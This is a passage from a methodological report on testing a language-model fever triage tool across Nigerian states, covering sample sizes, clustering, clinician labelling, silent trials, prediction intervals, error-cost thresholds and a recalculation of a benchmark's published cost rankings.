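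Hodges, Crissman and colleagues (2025) examined how community health workers in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria used AI tools on smartphones. They focused on how teams developed and introduced the tools, so their work is more useful for planning a rollout than for estimating triage errors.

The language-model studies in Nairobi and Kano do not cover young children in a high-transmission area during the rainy season, the combination that matters most in Zamfara.

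### A checklist for reading a field study

The official can compare any field study with the new state on six points. The last column describes a close match for Zamfara. If a paper omits one of these details, its researchers may be able to supply it.

| What to check | Nairobi trial | Kano study | Close match for Zamfara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 16 private clinics in and around one city | Two private clinics in one city | Public primary health centres, including rural ones |
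| Months | April to July | January to May, in the dry season | The rains and the meningitis season |
| Ages | 23% under five | 6% under five | The same age mix as the clinics that will use the tool |
| Illness counts | 59 patients given malaria drugs | 15 patients with malaria | Hundreds of positive RDTs, many mild fevers with other causes, and some meningitis |
| Emergencies | Excluded if they needed immediate referral | Physicians rated 33% of patients seriously ill, but the paper does not say how many needed emergency referral | Included and counted separately |
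| Model version | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | Not named | The model and prompt that the clinics will use |

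## Designing a test across states

The field studies in Nairobi and Kano included few of the patients who matter most in Zamfara, so a triage tool still needs testing there. For a single decision, a ministry may only need to test its own clinics. But Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that a study at one site cannot directly show how well a model transfers to others. Patients at one site share staff, local illnesses and referral habits. A test in several states, where these vary, can show which of them affect a model's errors.

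### Choosing states and seasons

The states chosen should differ in the amount of malaria, the length of the rainy season and the other epidemic fevers, which are the three things most likely to matter. The easiest clinics to test are near a capital city or belong to an organisation that already uses the tool, but choosing states for that reason could produce six sites with much the same patients. Here is one possible set of six states chosen for their differences.

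| State | Malaria in young children | Rainy season | What the state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyo | Moderate | Long | Real patients from the benchmark's home state, to compare with its vignettes |
| Lagos | Very low | Long | Mild fevers that are almost never malaria |
| Ondo | Moderate | Long | Lassa fever, with about as much malaria as Oyo |
| Ebonyi | Very high | Long | High malaria in the south |
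| Zamfara | Very high | Short | High malaria concentrated in a few months |
| Kebbi | High | Short | Meningitis in children who often test positive for malaria |

Some of these states are useful to compare in pairs. In the National Malaria Elimination Programme's 2025 survey, 25.5% of young children in Ondo tested positive for malaria by RDT, close to Oyo's figure. If a model does much worse in Ondo than in Oyo, malaria prevalence is unlikely to be the reason. Ebonyi and Zamfara also have similar malaria figures, so a large gap between their results would suggest another cause, such as the season, the language or the quality of the records. Comparing one pair cannot show which of these is responsible. Kebbi and Zamfara are neighbours, and the gap between their results gives a rough idea of how much results vary between fairly similar states.

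Both northern states in the set have a lot of malaria, which is a weakness. Borno would be a good seventh state because it is in the far north but has slightly less malaria than Oyo. However, the armed conflict there limits where a research team can work.

Within each state, the team should draw clinics at random from the official list, with separate draws for towns and rural areas. If a clinic drops out, its replacement should come from the same draw.

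Each state needs two rounds of testing. One in September and October would cover the malaria peak in the north, and one in February and March would include meningitis and Lassa fever. The rains start earlier in the south, so the team should check these months against each state's malaria rapid diagnostic test counts. If there is money for only six rounds instead of twelve, it would be better to test three states in both seasons than to test the north in the rains and the south in the dry season. With the second design, nobody could tell a regional difference from a seasonal one.

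### How many emergencies the test needs

The most dangerous error is keeping an emergency patient at the clinic. The team should count an emergency as missed if the model outputs TREAT HERE or gives no usable answer, and should separately report emergencies rated REFER TODAY.

If a model misses 1% of emergencies, the chance that it catches all of *n* emergencies is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300. A test with 300 emergencies and no misses therefore rules out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence. IyàwóBench has only 100 emergencies. Gabriel and colleagues give a confidence interval of 96.4% to 100% for models' perfect safety scores on it, so the true miss rate could be more than 3% even on cases like its vignettes.

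If 2% of feverish patients are emergencies, finding 300 takes 15,000 consultations in each state. If only 1% are, it takes 30,000.

A test that allows no misses can also fail a good model. A model that misses only 0.2% of emergencies has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 300. A larger test can allow one or two misses and still rule out the same 1% miss rate.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Consultations, if 2% are emergencies | Chance that a model with a 0.2% miss rate passes |
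|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 23,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 300 emergencies, finds one miss and then extends the test to 475, it gives the model a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Measuring over-triage takes far fewer consultations than measuring missed emergencies. About 400 mild patients are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of them that a model refers. A clinic where 90% of fevers are mild would see that many in about 450 fever consultations. A state can therefore learn within weeks whether a tool would overload its hospitals, long before it knows how often the tool misses emergencies.

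Many published tests are too small for either purpose. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a common rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, but recommends calculating the number from the precision the decision requires. The IyàwóBench interval shows that 100 emergencies are too few if the acceptable miss rate is 1%.

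### Allowing for similar patients within clinics

The figure of 300 assumes that each emergency provides independent evidence. In practice, one clinic may record breathing rates badly for every child, so a model that misses one of its patients is more likely to miss the next. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 if patients in the same clinic are no more alike than any others to 1 if they are identical. With *m* emergencies from each clinic, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

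design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 20 emergencies per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The state then needs 585 emergencies from about 29 clinics, which means 29,250 consultations. Six states would need 175,500 consultations for a single season, about 18 times as many patients as the Nairobi trial enrolled.

Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients at the same clinics. When the ICC is 0.05, these numbers give as much information as 300 independent emergencies.

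| Clinics in the state | Emergencies per clinic | Total emergencies | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | No number is enough | – | – |
| 20 | 57 | 1,140 | 57,000 |
| 30 | 19 | 570 | 28,500 |
| 60 | 6 or 7 | 380 | 19,000 |

The top row follows from the formula because a clinic can't provide more information than 1/ICC independent patients (20 here), however many patients it contributes. Fifteen clinics could therefore approach the information from 300 independent patients but not reach it.

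Clinics of unequal size raise the total further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that allows for this:

design effect = 1 + ICC × ((*cv*² + 1) × *m* − 1)

Here *cv* is the standard deviation of the clinic sizes divided by their average. If *cv* is 0.6, the design effect rises from 1.95 to 2.31, and the test needs about 690 emergencies from the state.

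The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption, and the team cannot check it if the test has no misses. The team could use a pilot to estimate the ICC for a more common error, such as over-triage, and then repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower value.

The timetable depends on how many patients the clinics see, and the published figures for the Iyawo platform differ enormously. The first IyàwóBench paper describes 1,200 encounters at 19 clinics in 15 days, or about four per clinic per day. Gabriel and Olawuyi write that the platform handles 60,000 encounters a day at 50 clinics, or 1,200 per clinic per day. The lower figure is much more plausible for a primary health centre. At four feverish patients a day each, 29 clinics would need about eight months to reach 29,250 consultations, which is longer than a malaria season. The team should count patients in the clinics' registers before promising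 a date.

### Cheaper samples and their biases

**Enriched sampling** deliberately includes a larger share of likely emergencies, as in the earlier suggestion to review every patient with a danger sign and a random tenth of the others. If 1,500 of a state's 15,000 feverish patients have a danger sign, clinicians would review 2,850 cases instead of 15,000.

The smaller sample includes few of the hardest cases. If 240 of the 300 emergencies have a danger sign and 60 do not, the sample includes all 240 but only about 6 of the 60. A model that misses none of those 6 could still miss up to 39% of emergencies without a danger sign, or 8% of all emergencies. If the team left out patients without danger signs, it could report a perfect score for a model that sends home every child with early meningitis and no danger signs.

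In **hospital tracing**, researchers start with emergency admissions and look up what the clinic recorded at each patient's first visit. One large hospital may supply hundreds of emergencies in a few months. Patients whom a clinic first sent home are the most useful, because their clinic notes show what a real miss looks like.

But tracing leaves out anyone who died at home or could not afford the journey. In a remote area, they may be a large share of the cases the clinic missed, so a tool could look safest where access to hospital is worst. Tracing also finds patients whose condition changed after the visit. A child in a coma on Wednesday may have had only a mild fever at the clinic on Monday, and reviewers should judge the case on Monday's findings.

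Pooling combines emergencies from several states. If a model misses none of 50 emergencies from each of six states, its average miss rate is below 1%, ignoring clustering. For Zamfara alone, no misses in 50 emergencies only rules out a miss rate above 5.8%. A model that missed 4% of emergencies in Zamfara and none elsewhere would have about a one in eight chance of passing the pooled test.

Pooling patients across states is easier to defend for emergencies with a clear danger sign, because these probably look much the same in every state. The team could combine those cases and spend most of the local budget on finding emergencies without such a sign.

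### Agreeing on the correct answers

At least two clinicians from the state should label each case independently, without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The clinicians should know what the state's clinics can treat and how far away the hospitals are.

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians each call 90% of patients mild and agree on 90% of cases. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

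kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

This is less than half of the possible improvement, which is too weak a basis for judging a model. The team should calculate kappa for each state and urgency level.

Panels in different states may also differ in how readily they refer children to hospital. If Kebbi's clinicians would refer more of the same children than Lagos's would, the same model will appear to under-triage more in Kebbi. To detect this, every panel should label the same 60 or so cases, mixed in with its own state's cases.

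Even rare labelling mistakes can invalidate a test for a 1% miss rate. Suppose a panel wrongly labels 1% of the 13,500 mild patients as emergencies. That adds 135 false emergencies to the 300 real ones. A perfect model would keep all 135 at the clinic and so appear to miss 31% of emergencies. A new panel should therefore review every apparent miss, mixed with other cases so that it cannot tell which are in dispute. Reviewing only the apparent misses would favour the model, because emergencies wrongly labelled as mild would stay hidden.

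In the Kano study, Abaluck and colleagues meant to show physicians the two care plans in random order, but for almost the first four weeks a software error always put the original plan first. Physicians tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so for these ratings the researchers used only the 491 of 660 visits that came after the correction. A short pilot with invented patients might have caught the error.

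Laboratory tests can settle part of the question. Microscopy can confirm malaria parasites, a blood count can confirm severe anaemia, and hospitals can test the spinal fluid of patients with suspected meningitis. In Kano, research staff collected extra blood and urine samples after the physician had seen the patient and did not release the results during the visit, so they could not influence the physician's decisions. A multi-state study could do the same, and it should also test a random sample of patients whom nobody suspects of serious illness.

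Few clinics can run every test on every patient. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* accepts a sensible substitute outcome where the best test is not feasible. For patients sent home, staff could telephone after three days and again after two weeks, and record any hospital admission or death as the substitute outcome.

Losing touch with even a small share of patients can hide enough missed emergencies to distort the measured miss rate. If 13,500 patients go home and staff cannot reach 10% of them, 1,350 have no known outcome. If one in 200 of these had an unrecognised emergency, about seven missed emergencies would go uncounted, whereas a 1% miss rate means three missed emergencies in 300. Staff could visit a random sample of the unreached patients at home to find out whether they did worse than the others.

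### Vignettes, real records and silent running

Synthetic vignettes are the cheapest source of cases, and only with them can clinicians in every state assess the same patient. Gabriel and Olawuyi estimate that repeating their whole evaluation takes about 30 minutes and costs $2 to $5. But vignettes lack the omissions and odd wording of real notes.

Past clinic records have those faults, which makes them a more realistic test, but they can also contain the answer. A note that ends "suspected meningitis, referred" reveals the health worker's decision, so the team has to remove everything written after triage, including later test results. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that models relying on later investigations may lack important inputs when they are used. If a clinic triages patients on arrival and does the RDT afterwards, the model should not be given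 the result.

Testing on real patients can also reveal where a model fails. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) divided patients from new hospitals into those who resembled the patients used to build a model and those who did not. They used Dutch data on deaths after heart valve procedures. In some comparisons, the model seemed poor overall but did as well as before on patients like those used to build it. In others, it did acceptably overall but badly for one group.

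A triage team could separate patients who resemble an IyàwóBench vignette, such as a child with uncomplicated malaria, from those who don't, such as a child with diphtheria. It would need to record each patient's findings and final diagnosis as well as the triage level.

In silent running, also called a silent trial, the system assesses real patients as they arrive, but staff do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, says the system should be frozen, meaning nobody changes it during the trial. Silent running reveals problems that do not show up in old records, such as answers that arrive after the patient has left. It cannot show whether health workers would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit.

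*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer compared the system's output with what was wrong with the patients at that site. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

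*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a looser version of such a trial at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions about patients preparing for surgery before putting their questions to a language-model chatbot. The chatbot couldn't influence the decision for the current patient, but staff could learn from an answer and treat the next patient differently. A Nigerian trial could avoid this by hiding the answers until the end.

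Hiding the model's outputs from the health worker creates an ethical problem when the model flags an emergency and the health worker sends the child home. A physician outside the clinic should review these disagreements the same day and call patients back if necessary. The researchers should record the health worker's original decision before this review, so that the data still show any emergency the health worker missed.

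### A programme in five stages

The cheap tests should come first, because a tool that fails one does not need an expensive test. The numbers below are suggestions for one state.

| Stage | Approximate size | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the state profile with the benchmark | No patients; a few days | An important local illness has no vignettes |
| 2. Run vignettes with local labels, including the paired versions | A few hundred cases | The model keeps any child with a clear danger sign at the clinic, or malaria information cancels a meningitis referral |
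| 3. Run past records from clinics and hospitals | 60 emergencies and 400 mild patients | The model misses three or more emergencies, or the records lack findings that it needs |
| 4. Run the system silently in both seasons | At least 300 emergencies, partly pooled with other states | The model exceeds the allowed number of misses, or answers come too late |
| 5. Let health workers use it under supervision, then run a trial | A few clinics, then many | Staff follow harmful advice, or hospitals cannot cope with the referrals |

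The limit in stage 3 is three misses because a model with a true miss rate of 1% would miss three or more of 60 emergencies only about 2% of the time. Passing this stage proves much less than failing it, since a model with a true miss rate of 3% would also usually pass.

Failure at one stage does not have to end the programme. If a model fails stage 2 because the prompt is unclear, the developer can change the prompt and repeat the stage, using new vignettes to avoid fitting the prompt to the old ones.

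*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a similar sequence of tests of each component, silent running, evaluation with clinicians in charge, and monitoring. It recommends writing down the conditions for each step in advance and naming a clinician and a technical specialist responsible for that step. It states that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify live use.

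A programme that covers both seasons could last a year, and the company behind the model may retire it before the programme ends. The team should therefore store every input and label. During silent running the model does not affect care, so the stored records can test a replacement model just as fairly. Records from stage 5 would give a less fair test, because the model's advice may change what health workers ask and write down.

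### Permissions, languages and equipment

Published Nigerian studies give examples of the approvals required. The Oyo State Primary Healthcare Board approved the deployment that supplied IyàwóBench's statistics. The Kano State Health Research Ethics Committee and an ethics board at Yale University both approved the Kano study. A six-state test should allow time for separate decisions in each state, and the team should ask Nigeria's National Health Research Ethics Committee whether a single national review could replace any of them.

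Gabriel and colleagues write that fully synthetic data need no ethics review under the national committee's guidelines. Stage 2 might therefore begin while the team waits for permission to use real records. Silent running involves real patients, even though it does not change their care. The Singapore hospital classed its chatbot study as quality assessment and required no ethics approval, but a Nigerian team should not assume that its own committees would agree.

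Data protection affects the choice of model. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 treats health information as sensitive and restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, where many language models run. Removing names and telephone numbers may not make the notes anonymous, because a note about a rare illness in a small village can still identify a patient. The team could run an open model on a server in Nigeria, or get legal advice on a contract that prevents the provider from keeping the data.

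Gabriel and Olawuyi protected privacy by leaving out locations below state level and dates more precise than the month. A multi-state test needs somewhat more detail, because analysts have to know which patients came from the same clinic. A random code for each clinic is enough, with the key kept in a separate file.

Language will also differ between states. The Iyawo platform works in English, Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, but many patients in Ebonyi speak Igbo. If nearly all the Hausa notes come from Zamfara and Kebbi, a poor result there could be due to either the language or the patients. Giving the model the same vignettes in each language would help separate the two, if a second translator checks the meaning.

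The test should run on the equipment clinics have. Health workers on the Iyawo platform use low-cost Android phones, often with unreliable internet, but Gabriel and colleagues tested all their models through online services. They caution that a model small enough to run on a phone may behave differently. If the connection fails for 5% of patients, those patients should stay in the results as cases without an answer, because leaving them out would overstate the tool's performance, most of all in remote areas.

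IyàwóBench allows an RDT result of "not done", but its vignettes also include oxygen saturation and blood pressure, which some clinics may be unable to measure. The team should also give the model each record with its gaps left in, and count those gaps by state. If two thirds of Zamfara's records lack an oxygen reading, compared with a tenth of Oyo's, a difference in accuracy between the states may be due more to equipment than to malaria.

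### What reporting guidance asks about sites

The main guidelines specify what researchers should report but set no minimum number of sites. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for studies of prediction models, covers the number and location of the centres and any differences between the places where researchers built and tested the model. It also covers how they chose the sample size and how they handled missing data and variation in performance between hospitals or countries. If people had to judge the outcome, the report should give their qualifications and explain any blinding. Debray and colleagues explain a companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, for data from several sites.

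Under TRIPOD-LLM, the version of TRIPOD for language models, a report should give the model's name and version, the number of people who labelled the cases and how well they agreed. Studies using patient records should also report patient characteristics in each setting, so a six-state report that gave only the combined total would fall short.

DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which a tool affects real care, so it applies at stage 5. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, which reprints the checklist, researchers should describe the intended patients and users, the current standard of care and the tool's place in it. For a triage tool, that includes whether the health worker sees the advice before or after the RDT.

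WHO's guidance on the ethics of AI in health is more general. According to *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research*, its considerations for developers include clarifying objectives, involving a range of stakeholders and understanding the context. In Zamfara, this would mean consulting the health workers and the hospitals that receive their referrals before choosing an acceptable miss rate.

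## Reading the results and deciding whether to extend the tool

Suppose the tool did worse in Zamfara than in Oyo. Before choosing a remedy, the ministry needs to know how much of the gap comes from Zamfara having a harder mix of patients and how much comes from the tool making more errors there on the same kinds of patients.

### Splitting a difference between two states

Take 100 emergencies from each state, and count an emergency as caught only if the model rates it REFER NOW. These numbers are invented.

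| Emergencies caught | Oyo | Zamfara |
|---|---|---|
| With a clear danger sign | 80 of 80 | 60 of 60 |
| Without one | 15 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| All | 95% | 80% |

If the model had kept its Oyo error rates in Zamfara, it would have caught all 60 emergencies with a danger sign and 30 of the other 40 (75%), for a total of 90. Case mix therefore accounts for 5 points of the 15-point gap, and the model's higher error rates in Zamfara account for the other 10.

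Doing the calculation in the other order gives a different split. With Oyo's patients and Zamfara's error rates, the model would also have caught 90, so the error rate would account for 5 points and case mix for 10. Five points can go to either cause because Zamfara has more of the patients on whom the model did worse. An official in Zamfara should use the first order, since the state can't choose its patients but a better tool could recover the 10 points that this order attributes to the error rate. The split is also imprecise because the fall from 75% to 50% is based on only 60 patients. The true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 points.

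Two models can lose similar amounts of accuracy for different reasons. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The accuracy of a model predicting whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days fell from 70% in general patients to 53% in patients with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different characteristics. The accuracy of a model predicting who had public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same characteristics had different chances of being insured. Income mattered most, perhaps because living costs differ between the states.

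In the hospital example, the two groups differed in nearly every recorded characteristic, but two diagnoses contributed most to the loss, and most of the other characteristics contributed little or nothing. A state profile can likewise list many differences that have no effect on a triage tool.

Some patients in the new region have no counterpart in the original data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares error rates only for the kinds of people common in both places, and measures the loss in performance on rare or unseen kinds separately. For a tool moved from Oyo, the separate measure would include patients with Lassa fever, for whom IyàwóBench gives no error rate.

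As another check, Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest weighting the new patients so that as a group they resemble the original ones. If the tool then does as well as it did on the original patients, case mix explains the drop in performance. If it still does much worse, either its developers fitted it too closely to the original data or the same findings imply a different outcome in the new patients.

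### Why an average over six states can mislead

If a tool catches 97% of emergencies in each of five states and 85% in a sixth, its average across the six states is 95%. A report that gave only the average would hide that the tool misses 15% of emergencies in the sixth state, five times the rate in the others.

This has happened with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) describe in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. Across 12 studies with 10,014 patients, the model predicted on average 1.02 times as many clots as there were, close to the ideal ratio of 1. But in a new population, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72.

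That range is a 95% prediction interval, which estimates how a tool will do in a new place. A confidence interval describes only the average. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give the usual formula:

average ± *t* × √(SE² + SD²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and SD is the standard deviation of the true results across places. The multiplier *t* depends on the number of places and is 2.78 for six places.

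Suppose average sensitivity over six states is 95%. Percentages cannot go above 100, so the calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the share caught divided by the share missed. For 95% this is 2.94. With an SD of 0.5 and an SE of 0.2, the interval is

2.94 ± 2.78 × √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 2.94 ± 1.50

Converted back to percentages, the prediction interval for sensitivity in a seventh state runs from 81% to 99%. The confidence interval for average sensitivity runs only from 93% to 97%, so a reader who saw just that interval would be far too confident about the new state. There is about a one in eight chance that sensitivity there is below 90%.

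Even 81% to 99% is probably too narrow, because the usual formula treats the SD as known, and six states are too few to estimate it well. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) simulated analyses of 4 to 20 studies and found that intervals from this formula often missed the true result in a new study, particularly when there were few studies. Its own method allows for uncertainty in the SD and gives somewhat wider intervals. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports that its intervals usually reach the intended 95% coverage with more than three studies.

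That 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that when there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly every possible new result while others cover far too few. A ministry with one such interval cannot tell whether it covers nearly all of them or far too few.

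The formula also assumes that the seventh state resembles the six. A state with unusual conditions, such as the conflict in Borno, may fall outside the interval. If a state took part in the test, its own results should count for more than any interval based on the others.

Prediction intervals suit errors that occur in every state. If a model sends no emergencies home in one state, the log-odds of that error are infinite there and the formula fails. Sending an emergency home is the rarest and worst error, so the ministry should apply the test plan's limits on misses to each state separately.

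### Tuned systems and limits set in advance

If the developers froze the model and prompt before the test, the results from all six states are fair. If they used those results to improve the prompt or a cut-off, the same results will overstate how well the tool performs. They can avoid this by tuning the system on five states and testing it on the sixth, then repeating the process until each state has been the test state once. They have to restart the tuning from the beginning each time, because Zamfara is not a fair test of a prompt written by someone who has already seen the tool's errors there.

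*Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery, applied this method to hospitals. The researchers left out one centre at a time and calculated prediction intervals for a new one. To keep the estimates stable, they used only the 7 of 11 centres that contributed at least 50 patients. The results therefore give little information about small centres, which is a problem if most of the places that will use a tool are small.

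The ministry should also write down the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. Otherwise it may treat "no significant difference" as a pass. Suppose a model catches 48 of 50 emergencies in Oyo and 43 of 50 in Zamfara. The 10-point difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss as large as 21 points. If the agreed limit was 5 points, the result is inconclusive, and the ministry needs data from more patients before it can decide.

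### From error costs to a referral threshold

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how bad each error is. Gabriel and Olawuyi propose these penalties for errors at a typical Nigerian clinic, in arbitrary units.

| Correct level | Rated TREAT HERE | Rated REFER TODAY | Rated REFER NOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT HERE | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| REFER TODAY | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| REFER NOW | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Take a patient who either has a mild illness or is an emergency, and suppose that the only choices are TREAT HERE and REFER NOW. The threshold rule from the outbreak example then applies, with a miss costing 20 and an unnecessary referral costing 3. Referral is better when the chance of an emergency, *p*, satisfies

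*p* > 3 / (3 + 20) = 13%

Among 100 such patients, keeping everyone would miss 13 emergencies, for a total penalty of 260, while referring everyone would lead to 87 unnecessary referrals, for a total penalty of 261.

Adding REFER TODAY as an option changes the answer, because its expected loss, (1 − *p*) + 8*p*, is the lowest of the options when *p* is between about 8% and 20%. With these weights, the patient should stay where they are if *p* is below 8%, go to hospital the same day if it is between 8% and 20%, and go immediately if it is above 20%.

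The weights are open to dispute because they make a missed emergency less than seven times as bad as an unnecessary emergency referral, and many parents and doctors would put the ratio far higher. At 200 to 1, the ratio in the earlier outbreak example, the threshold for choosing immediate referral over staying is a 0.5% chance of an emergency. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative and say that each health system would need to set its own.

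Scarce hospital beds raise the threshold between staying and immediate referral, because an unnecessary referral may then delay care for someone sicker. In Gabriel and Olawuyi's scenario for hospitals near capacity, the penalty for an unnecessary emergency referral is 8 instead of 3. If the penalty for a missed emergency is still 20, the threshold rises from 13% to 29%. In their scenario where missing emergencies is catastrophic, the penalty for a miss is 50, and the threshold falls to 6% if the penalty for an unnecessary referral is 3.

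Long distances can raise or lower the threshold. Doubling the cost of an unnecessary referral to 6 raises it from 13% to 23%, but also doubling the cost of a miss to 40 brings it back to 13%. Officials should therefore estimate how distance affects both costs before telling remote clinics to refer fewer patients.

If a model returns only a triage level, the ministry has no probability to compare with a threshold. It can instead use the test results to count the emergencies in each group of patients. If 15 of every 100 patients with a week of fever whom the model kept at the clinic were emergencies, a simple rule outside the model should send that group to hospital the same day.

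### Checking the published cost totals

Gabriel and Olawuyi multiply each model's errors by these costs and divide the total by the 200 vignettes. They conclude that Llama 3.3 70B is the better choice for a typical clinic because its reported average cost is 1.86, compared with 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their cost matrix cannot produce these averages.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 51 same-day cases REFER NOW, for a penalty of 2 each, and 4 TREAT HERE, for a penalty of 5 each. It also referred 19 mild patients. The paper does not separate these into same-day and immediate referrals, so their penalty is between 1 and 3 each. The total is between 141 and 179, or at most 0.90 per vignette. The table gives the recalculated penalties and those for the earlier illustrative clinic, where only 2% of patients are emergencies.

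| Average cost per patient | Benchmark | Illustrative clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.59–1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.82–3.84 | 0.36–0.45 |
| Rating everyone REFER NOW | 1.20 | 2.86 |

On the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower error penalty than Llama 3.3 70B, the reverse of the published order. The published figures may come from a different penalty matrix in the code, so anyone planning to use them should check which matrix produced them.

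The paper also calls a model viable for deployment if its average cost is below 1.5. Sending every patient to hospital as an emergency would meet that standard on the benchmark, so the cut-off is not a useful guide.

Llama 3.1 8B delays 77% of emergencies at the illustrative clinic, but it still ranks best or close to it because the matrix gives a delayed emergency a weight of only 8. If the ministry thinks such a delay is as bad as 40 unnecessary same-day referrals, Llama 3.3 70B ranks above it even under the least favourable assumptions. A ministry should agree on the weights first, try a range of them, and distrust any ranking that changes within that range.

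### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the results show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for each illness, different overall score | Case mix | Reweight the score |
| Too many or too few referrals for most illnesses | Threshold does not suit the state | Adjust it with local labels |
| Errors concentrated in one season or an outbreak | Same findings need a different decision | Add the month and outbreak news to the prompt |
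| Errors concentrated in illnesses the benchmark lacks | Missing cases | Add those illnesses, improve the tool and retest |
| Too many missed emergencies after these changes | Unknown, or beyond repair for now | Withhold the tool |

**Reweighting** corrects the estimate of how a tool will perform but does not change the tool. It can be very accurate when only prevalence differs. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested a non-medical detector on three sets of data. In the two where true cases were common, 95.5% of its alarms were correct on average. In the third, where true cases made up 10.5%, only 18.3% of its alarms were correct. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, but that calculation used the detector's sensitivity in the third set, which an official in a new state would not yet know.

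Developers can also reweight a model's training data, with mixed results. Dockès and colleagues predicted who smoked in a large British health study, using training and test groups of different ages. Reweighting helped a simple model but made a more flexible one worse.

**Adjusting thresholds** can do more harm than good if nobody checks which patients the new threshold clears. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested a system that either clears lung cancer patients or passes them to a doctor for review. Of the 123 patients in the test, 28 had died within two years, a lower death rate than in the original data.

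| | Patients needing review | Patients who died but whom the system had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, before correction for prevalence | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for the two outcomes | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the workload, but the system then cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual summary measure, the share of patients whose true outcome was among those the system listed as possible, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Because most patients survived, survivors largely determined both that measure and the single threshold.

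Separate thresholds were much safer but saved almost no work, because there were too few deaths to set them precisely. With a 10% error target, the method needs at least nine labelled deaths before it can clear anyone. By the same formula, a triage tool with a 1% target would need at least 99 labelled emergencies, or about 5,000 fever consultations where 2% are emergencies. Li and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on different patients, so the final test would need more emergencies in addition to these 99.

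*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of whether compressed language models could replace the full versions. The models accepted or rejected statements from patient records. With a single threshold and a 5% target for disagreement, one compressed model disagreed with its full version on 17.4% of the statements it rejected. Separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting solved this, sometimes by passing every rejection to the full model. These results measure agreement with the full model, which can itself be wrong.

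When the correct answers themselves have changed, reweighting is not enough and new local labels are necessary, though these also have limits. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of models that sort text, turned some confident correct answers into errors. With 5% changed, recalibration on new labels let the systems answer 52% of cases, and 91% of those answers were correct. With 10% changed, no system could meet its target on any cases.

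Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Snell and colleagues estimated the chance that a breast cancer model would meet preset standards in a new population. Adjusting the model's baseline risk to local data raised that chance from 22% to 67%. For a model for leg clots, the chance was only 3% even after the adjustment.

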